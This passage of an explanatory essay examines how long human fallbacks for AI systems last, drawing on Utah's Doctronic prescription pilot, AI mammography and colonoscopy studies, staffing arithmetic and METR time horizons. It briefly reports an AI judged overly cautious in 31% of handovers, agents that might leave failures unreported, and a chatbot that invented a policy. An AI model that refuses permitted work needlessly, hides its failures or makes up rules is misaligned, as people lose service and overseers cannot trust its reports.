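Clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board. This is evidence that an extra doctor would change few decisions. It is weaker evidence that the AI is safe, because doctors may disagree with each other mostly over harmless details and with the AI over dangerous ones.

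After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the reported disagreements "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower, and the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The later KUER data include 13 renewals in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety, which is more than 2% even if doctors reviewed all of the nearly 600 completed renewals. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but a doctor who reviews a renewal first can stop it before it harms anyone, so the first phase's record does not show that the second would be safe. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

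Eleven members of the medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot from the news, asked the state in March to halt it. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) said that doctors were reviewing every refill. They do so only during the first phase.

Doctors judged 31% of the AI's clinical handovers overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Unlike Waymo, Doctronic has published some evidence of how many of its handovers were needless. The state says its agreements ensure that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases, but that is hard to believe at $4 a renewal. If a doctor costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review uses up the whole fee, so Doctronic gains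 by leaving the doctor out, much as caption providers did under a flat rate.

Some missing information would not trigger a handover. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The system can ask whether a patient has had a blood test, but the patient may not know the result. Better use of health records, which the state's slides list among the changes to the pilot, would help more than better questions.

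### One radiologist instead of two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. A breast cancer screening trial there tested removing one of them for some mammograms. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the standard two readings or screening with AI, which gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, on higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas.

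If a tenth of mammograms get the top score, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% cut. Interim results from the trial showed a 44% cut, the news service ecancer reported.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) gives the full results. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. The other cancers, called interval cancers, were found between screenings. They are a good measure of silent errors because a missed tumor is usually discovered later, whatever the radiologist thought at the time. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

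This is better evidence than Utah's because it compares what happened to patients. Utah's main measure is agreement with doctors, so an AI could fail the test because it was right where doctors were wrong, or pass despite copying their mistakes.

The trial supports removing the second radiologist from most readings, but not removing both, because a person still read every mammogram. It also used a single AI system in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced, so a screening program with less experienced staff might see a smaller benefit.

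### Whether a required person can do the job

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic objection to human fallbacks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who must also take over when something goes wrong. But the operator gets little practice, because the machine does the ordinary work. Even a motivated person loses attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

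The objection applies to some fallbacks more than others. A postal keyer reads thousands of bad addresses in a shift and stays in practice. A doctor who checks one renewal in 20 gets much less practice, and someone who watches a nearly perfect system may get none. Practice alone is not enough, though, since the remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus did that kind of work for a living.

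Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green cites research on human judgment to argue that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting for its biases. Requiring oversight may then do harm, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm and lets them blame front-line staff for its mistakes. Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its staff can oversee it, before the public decides whether to approve its use. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify a test of whether the overseers catch errors.

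*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence that people lose skill. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

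The study was observational, covered 19 experienced doctors and lasted only six months, so patients or workloads may have changed at the same time. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the earlier rate without AI. A loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for could explain this, but so could a change in patients that lowered detection in all examinations. If doctors had merely become less attentive when the AI was off, they might recover quickly. The result is a good reason to run a longer, randomized study, but it does not establish how much skill doctors lose.

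### Practice, audits, responsibility and appeals

One remedy for lost skill is to schedule work without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or train on simulators, though she warned that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. Hospitals could similarly set aside some colonoscopies for doctors to do without AI. Doctors might miss more growths in those sessions, so the hospital would be accepting some harm now in return for better fallbacks later. Where that is unacceptable, doctors could practice on recorded examinations.

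An organization can audit whether a reviewer is paying attention by putting cases with known errors into the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. An approval rate can't show this. If the reviewer misses most of the errors, the organization should change the job or stop counting the review as a safeguard. These audits would supply the evidence Green wants from agencies, at a modest cost.

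Another reply is that someone must be answerable when things go wrong. In Utah, every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the licensing standards for the professionals involved have not changed. But in the office's agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against doctors who serve only as the named prescriber. Patients keep the right to sue, although Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* notes that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for harm. The state has since asked for changes to those terms.

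A named doctor who never sees the case adds little to safety. Elish (2019) calls people who take the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone." A company can also be held responsible with no person in the process, as Air Canada was when it had to pay for a policy its chatbot invented. The argument for requiring a human is strongest for licensed work, where a regulator can stop a careless professional from practicing, but only if the regulator keeps that power and the professional can refuse to sign.

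A right of appeal can be valuable even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the system. Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 50 of them wrongly, so it is right 95% of the time. Of those 50, 30 appeal, and so do 60 of the 950 it was right to refuse. A reviewer who is also right 95% of the time would correct 28 or 29 of the mistakes and wrongly overturn three correct refusals, leaving about 25 wrong decisions instead of 50. Errors fall this much because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so a third of the appeals are justified.

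An appeal to a human reviewer corrects the software's mistakes only if the reviewer judges the case afresh. Applicants can also bring facts the software never had, such as proof that a debt in their file belongs to someone else, so the reviewer may be more accurate on appeals than on ordinary cases.

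## Estimating how long a fallback will last

The law can require a human fallback no matter how good the system becomes, but the operator usually decides how many people to employ. That number depends mainly on how much work the system sends them, so a forecast can start with a staffing calculation.

### The staffing formula

The number of people an operator needs at any moment is

people on duty = cases per hour × request rate × handling time in hours ÷ share of time spent working.

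The product of the first three terms is the hours of work that arrive each hour, and the division allows for time staff spend waiting for the next request. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases an hour and asks for help in 2% of them, and each request takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours. The service then makes 200 requests an hour, which take ten hours of work. If staff spend 80% of their time working on requests, the operator needs 12.5 people, so it schedules 13.

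If volume triples every year while the request rate halves, the operator needs 50% more staff each year, because 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. After three years, the request rate is an eighth of what it was, but the operator has 3.4 times as many people on duty. To need fewer people while volume triples, the operator would have to cut the request rate by more than two-thirds a year.

Growth like that stops once the service has reached most of its possible customers. If volume levels off after the third year and the request rate keeps halving, the number of staff falls below its starting level by the end of the fifth year. A growing headcount is therefore weak evidence that a fallback role will last.

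The average handling time per request can also rise, because systems tend to take over the quick requests first. Suppose half of all requests take one minute and half take five. If a better system takes over all the one-minute requests, the number left for people halves, but their work falls by only a sixth.

### Spare staff and new places

Requests arrive unevenly, so an operator needs more people than the average workload suggests. A common rule in queueing theory is to staff for the average number of busy people plus the square root of that number. At that staffing level, if requests arrive independently, between a fifth and a third of them have to wait for a free person.

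Under this rule, a service with enough work to occupy an average of 100 people needs 110 staff, who are busy 91% of the time, while a service with enough work for four needs six, who are busy 67% of the time. The smaller service therefore needs over a third more staff for each hour of work. As requests become rarer, staff spend less of their time working, so the last jobs disappear more slowly than the work does.

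The square-root margin is far too small when one event confuses many systems at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. Waymo also has to plan for outages at its own centers. According to its letter to Senator Markey, if one of its four centers fails, the work moves automatically to the others. If all four were the same size, any three would have to handle the whole load, so agents could be busy at most 75% of the time on an ordinary day.

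Expansion into new places or tasks can raise the request rate again. Suppose a driverless-taxi company's cars request help on 1% of trips in familiar cities and 5% in a new one. When the new city makes up a quarter of all trips, the overall rate is 2%, twice the rate before the expansion, even though the cars drive no worse anywhere. An outsider who sees only the company-wide rate could mistake expansion for a technical setback. To prevent this, the company would have to publish the rate separately for each city and year of launch.

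### Working backwards from Waymo's staffing

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, or 70 × 60 × 24 × 7 = 705,600 agent-minutes a week. Divided by 400,000 paid trips a week, that is about 1.8 minutes per trip. This figure includes idle time and other duties, so it is an upper limit on the average time agents spent responding to requests from the cars.

The formula can be turned round to estimate the request rate that Waymo keeps secret:

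requests per trip = 1.8 × share of time spent working ÷ handling time in minutes.

If agents spent half their time on requests and each request took 30 seconds, the cars made about 1.8 requests per trip. If agents spent a quarter of their time on requests and each request took a minute, the cars made fewer than 0.5 requests per trip. Both scenarios fit the staffing figures, so those figures aren't enough to determine how often the cars need help. Waymo could narrow the range because it measures each agent's handling time and forecasts requests by city and time of day.

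Waymo told Markey that its staffing will change as requests per mile fall, but did not predict whether it would need more agents or fewer. Its cars have since passed half a million trips a week. If 70 agents are still enough and are no busier than before, the work per trip must have fallen by at least a fifth.

### How fast two fallbacks shrank

The US Postal Service employed about 32,000 keyers at the peak in the late 1990s and, according to USPS, just over 730 people at its last center in 2024. The number fell 44-fold over roughly 27 years, halving about every five years. According to the FCC, the share of captioned telephone minutes that involved a human assistant fell from about 85% in July 2021 to 15% in December 2023, halving about once a year.

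Part of the difference comes from comparing a headcount with a share. A share leaves out volume, so it can fall while the number of workers rises. A headcount also reflects typing speed, part-time hours and work unrelated to the fallback. When both cases are measured by the amount of work, the gap nearly closes:

| Case | Measure | Change | Period | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal keying | staff | 32,000 to 730 | 27 years | 5 years |
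| Postal keying | images a year | 19 billion to 1 billion | 28 years | 6.6 years |
| Captions | assisted share of minutes | 85% to 15% | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| Captions | assisted minutes a year | 362 million to about 105 million | 8.5 years | 4.8 years |

The last row depends on the earlier estimate that assistants still work on about 15% of minutes. It also starts in 2017, before any provider used fully automatic captions, so the decline, once it began, was much faster than that row implies. Someone in 2021 planning a career as a captioner would have needed the one-year figure, while someone budgeting for the whole service might prefer the figure in the last row.

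Neither decline was steady. The number of keyers halved about every three and a half years up to November 2011, when 1,900 were left, and then about every nine years up to 2024. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate would have predicted about 160 keyers in 2024, less than a quarter of the actual number. By then the centers had already consolidated, and the last one had taken on other tasks. The decline in assisted captioning may also have slowed. If the assisted share had kept halving every year, it would have averaged about 11% in 2024, but providers projected 15.5%.

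Two cases are not enough to establish a general rate of decline. In both, automation eventually did most of the work, and the service survived long enough to produce a record. Including sign-language interpreters, whose work software has not taken over, would lower the average rate. Including Presto's remote order takers would raise it, although their jobs disappeared because the company was failing. Money also affected how quickly automation replaced people. USPS had to pay for better readers before it could save on keyers, whereas a caption provider could earn more on its next call by handling it without the assistant.

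### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

Past declines cannot show how fast newer AI systems will improve. The best-known measure of that improvement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. This length is human working time, and the agent is often several times faster.

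Operators of fallbacks usually care about much higher success rates than 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one to the other. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

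2^(−t/h).

Each additional h of task length halves the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Setting the chance of success to 99% gives a task length of t = h × log₂(1/0.99), or about h/69. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR estimated at 320 minutes, the 99% horizon would be less than five minutes.

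The 50% horizon is about 69 times the 99% length, a gap of about six doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, agents would reach 99% success at a given task length about 2.2 years after they reached 50%. The wait would be 1.5 years at the 89-day doubling time METR found for models since 2024, and 3.3 years at the 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019. Ord estimated about four years, when METR put the doubling time at seven months.

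Each further nine of reliability takes another 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the 131-day pace. That is faster than Tesla's progress, which Karpathy guessed was two or three nines in five years, but METR's tasks are much easier to repeat and score than driving.

### Testing the model against METR's data

The constant-failure model matched METR's early data fairly well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

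Hamilton (2026) got a better fit with the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, typically about 0.6. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that agents do better than his model predicted on very long tasks and worse on short ones.

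That makes high reliability much further away. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about h/1,160, which is ten doublings behind the 50% horizon, or 3.7 years at 131 days per doubling. For Claude Opus 4.5, it would be 17 seconds instead of nearly five minutes. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, close to the original estimate. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

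Even these curves may be too optimistic, because they assume that failures vanish as tasks get shorter. Hamilton argues that the best systems still make some random errors on easy tasks. If an agent fails 2% of the time however short the task is, there is no task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, and waiting for longer horizons will not change that. METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

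The failure rate across a set of tasks can fall over time even if an agent gets no safer as it works through any one of them. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours. The failure rate across all remaining tasks is 28% in the first hour, 22% in the second and 16% in the third. The rate within each task stays constant, but the hard tasks tend to fail sooner, which leaves a growing share of easy ones.

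This matters for staffing because an operator can do more about failures caused by hard tasks than about random ones. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator that can recognize the tasks the model always fails needs people mainly for those.

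The conversion into years also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which is probably false. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. Many fallback requests take people only a few minutes, so agents might become reliable at them sooner than a steady doubling rate implies.

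The doubling time seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changing how the human times were estimated. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models have also become too capable for the test to measure well. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and by May it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

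### Why time horizons do not measure ambiguity

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. This is fair to the agents and to the people whose times METR records, but it excludes the ambiguous cases that the dispute about human fallbacks is about. A longer time horizon would not help an agent decide between the two J. Smiths.

The cases that reach a fallback are also atypical of tasks that take people the same amount of time. A postal keyer spends about four seconds on each address, but sees only addresses that two programs have already failed to read. Under the constant-failure model, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 99.99% chance of success on a typical four-second task, but success on typical tasks is a poor guide to success on tasks that earlier programs have failed.

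METR has begun to test models on less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, though the best models' designs had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Designing an evaluation takes judgment, which is closer to what a human fallback contributes, but the task doesn't test whether a model notices that a request has two meanings.

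### General capability and general forecasts

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

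That is a 27-fold improvement in the odds in 13 months. Another improvement of the same size would raise the score to about 95% by the end of 2027. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but the calculation shows how quickly a low score can stop being reassuring to anyone whose job depends on it staying low.

The index doesn't measure whether an agent can tell which of its projects have failed. If an agent with a 95% score could identify the 5% it failed, a client would need people only for those. Otherwise, the client would have to check every project or accept one bad result in 20. The same score is therefore consistent with a request rate of 5%, or with a request rate of zero and unreported failures in 5% of projects.

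Forecasts of general AI vary widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The term means roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Two days later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. Legg's forecast and Erdil's 2040 date are compatible because they are about different events, and a system could meet Legg's standard more than a decade before AI had automated all work.

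Other people's views differ at least as much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Ord told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away.

None of these dates marks the end of human fallbacks. USPS lost about 98% of its keyers without anything like general AI, so a narrow fallback can disappear long before general AI arrives. Even an AI better than any expert would face missing facts and unclear permissions. The forecasts are also little help in estimating how long companies will take to replace working equipment, or how much new business cheaper AI would bring. They matter most for fallbacks that handle difficult inputs across many kinds of work, such as general customer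 service, where a more capable model could take over a large part of the job at once.

### Three end dates

"When will the fallback end?" can mean when the system stops needing help on most cases, when the last staff leave, or when the law and customers stop requiring a person. These dates can be decades apart and need not come in that order. For captions, legal permission came first, in 2018. Automatic captions then passed half of all minutes around the end of 2022, and some assistants were still working when the FCC last published the split. Different observations should move a forecast of each date:

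| End date | Sooner if | Later if |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs no help on most cases | requests fall while audits find no more errors than before; the system gains access to missing records; users' answers settle more cases | the service enters new places or tasks; planted test cases reveal more silent errors; the operator adds compulsory checks |
| The last staff leave | volume levels off; operators pool staff or accept longer waits; the service closes | volume outgrows the fall in requests; staff take on other duties; requests arrive in bursts; the service promises an answer at any hour |
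| Nobody requires a person | regulators set a standard of evidence and systems meet it; customers who can easily choose a person stop doing so | new laws guarantee access to a person; a serious accident leads to tighter rules; courts make companies pay for their systems' mistakes |

A system often stops needing help on most cases early in the life of a fallback, and many do so before launch. Benchmarks are more useful for estimating this date than for estimating any other.

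The date when the last staff leave depends much more on volume. Suppose a service has 70 people on duty and cuts its request rate by 60% a year. If its volume grows by half each year, it needs 0.6 times as many people as the year before and is down to one person on duty after about eight years. If its volume doubles each year, it needs 0.8 times as many and takes 19 years. The AI improves at the same pace in both cases, so a forecaster who predicts its progress correctly but misjudges volume growth could be wrong by a decade.

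The operator has to decide whether to keep the last person on duty. Round-the-clock cover takes at least four full-time jobs, which might cost $300,000 a year. If only 3,000 requests a year remain, each costs $100. Unless an unanswered request does more than $100 of harm, the operator will be tempted to replace the person with a default rule, such as refusing the request or returning the parcel. Fallbacks for dangerous but rare events are therefore likely to outlast those for common but trivial ones, even if both systems are equally accurate. The operator could also share staff with other companies, which would keep the role going at a much lower volume.

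Technical progress is least useful for predicting when legal and customer requirements will end, but some evidence can be dated in advance. The EU's oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027, so ending them before then would require another change in the law. In Utah, the evidence to watch is when the state moves a group of medicines to the next phase. Even complete success there would not end the requirement, because doctors would still check a sample.
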